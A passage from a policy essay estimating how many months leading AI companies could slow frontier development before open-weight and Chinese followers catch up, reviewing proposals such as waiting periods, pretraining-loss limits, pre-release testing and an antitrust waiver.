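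The fraction *f* cancels out. With a gap of ten points and a pace of 14 points a year, the leaders can delay their progress by just under nine months before losing their lead, whether they stop completely or run at half speed. At half speed, that delay takes 17 months to accumulate.

The delay could be longer if followers depend on the leaders. Let *d* be the share of the followers' progress that slows in step with the leaders, because it comes from distilling their models or copying their methods. The gap then closes more slowly, and

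delay = *G* / ((1 − *d*)*v*).

The leaders would need a *d* of about 0.3 to gain an extra year and over 0.6 to gain two. The earlier estimate for leaders that withdrew their models and released no new methods also implies a *d* of about 0.3. A year is therefore plausible if the leaders withdrew their models, but two years would require followers to depend on the leaders for most of their progress. If the leaders had unreleased models five points better than their public ones, they would have about a year even if *d* were zero.

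Some advocates want a much longer slowdown than that. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a piece for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is "nowhere near that long".

| Who wants the time | What they would use it for | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Plan C | One company's safety work before it relies on AI to continue | 2–9 months |
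| Amodei | Alignment research on current models, and public debate | 1–2 years |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | Safety work with the US government's support | 1–3 years |
| Greenblatt, Plan A | Safety research and a slow, controlled build-up of AI | about 10 years |
| Lifland | Learning with high confidence how to build superhuman AI safely | many years |

Open-weight models would probably need seven to ten months to catch up. That is long enough for Plan C, though Greenblatt concedes in his summary that handing over to AI so quickly could be "janky", but it is shorter than Amodei's extra year. Anthropic's May paper said that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. That would be enough for Amodei and for the shorter versions of Plan B, but it depends on governments holding the followers back. Those measures would do nothing about open-weight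 models from American companies.

### Proposals in late 2026

Most current proposals ask for less than a pause. In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He also writes that the United States need not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown, so his proposal relies on the country having one, mainly over China.

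Amodei's second essay adds a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. The aim is to keep AI from designing its own successors without human understanding. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. If followers ignored the rule and kept up their pace, a delay of that length would take two to six ECI points off an eight-point gap. The leaders would probably stay ahead.

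Anthropic has committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that continuing it would cause delays of about two and four weeks, which would hardly affect the lead. A six-week delay to one pretraining run would matter even less, because research would continue and, by Lifland's estimate, dangerous abilities would arrive only two or three days later.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt common limits that don't depend on dates. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea in December but warned that basing limits on loss has drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which gives models much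 of their skill at science and coding.

That weakness would also help the leaders keep their lead. Companies that held their pretraining loss steady could still improve their models through reinforcement learning, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, so followers would take longer to catch up. But a limit tied to safety milestones has no fixed end date. If the milestones took two years to reach, followers could pass the leaders, unless the followers had adopted the same limit.

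Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed that companies submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first (Import AI). This could bring open-weight models a month closer to the best public models, but the leading companies could keep developing better ones during the tests.

Lifland's plan depends the most on having a lead. The leaders would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that they were serious. They would then try to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. If the talks failed, they would resume research and go as slowly as they could without losing to China. The size of the lead therefore limits how long they could negotiate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei's milder claim that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other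 ways to restrain China. Amodei supports three bills meant to restrain China, including one on chip security.

American competition law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown. Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate their pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the slowdown and said he would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, according to Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. He also said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver, according to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, using such public statements as evidence of an illegal agreement. They allege harm to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

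The waiver deals with the leaders' fear of one another and would not restrain open-weight developers. Without it, each company can slow down only until its nearest closed rival catches up. The waiver would let the leaders slow down together, limited only by their lead over everyone else, so the request depends on their having a lead over open-weight models.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Law360 reports that the Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging" (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). If the companies used an exemption to protect their profits, open-weight developers would be among the rivals best placed to take their customers.
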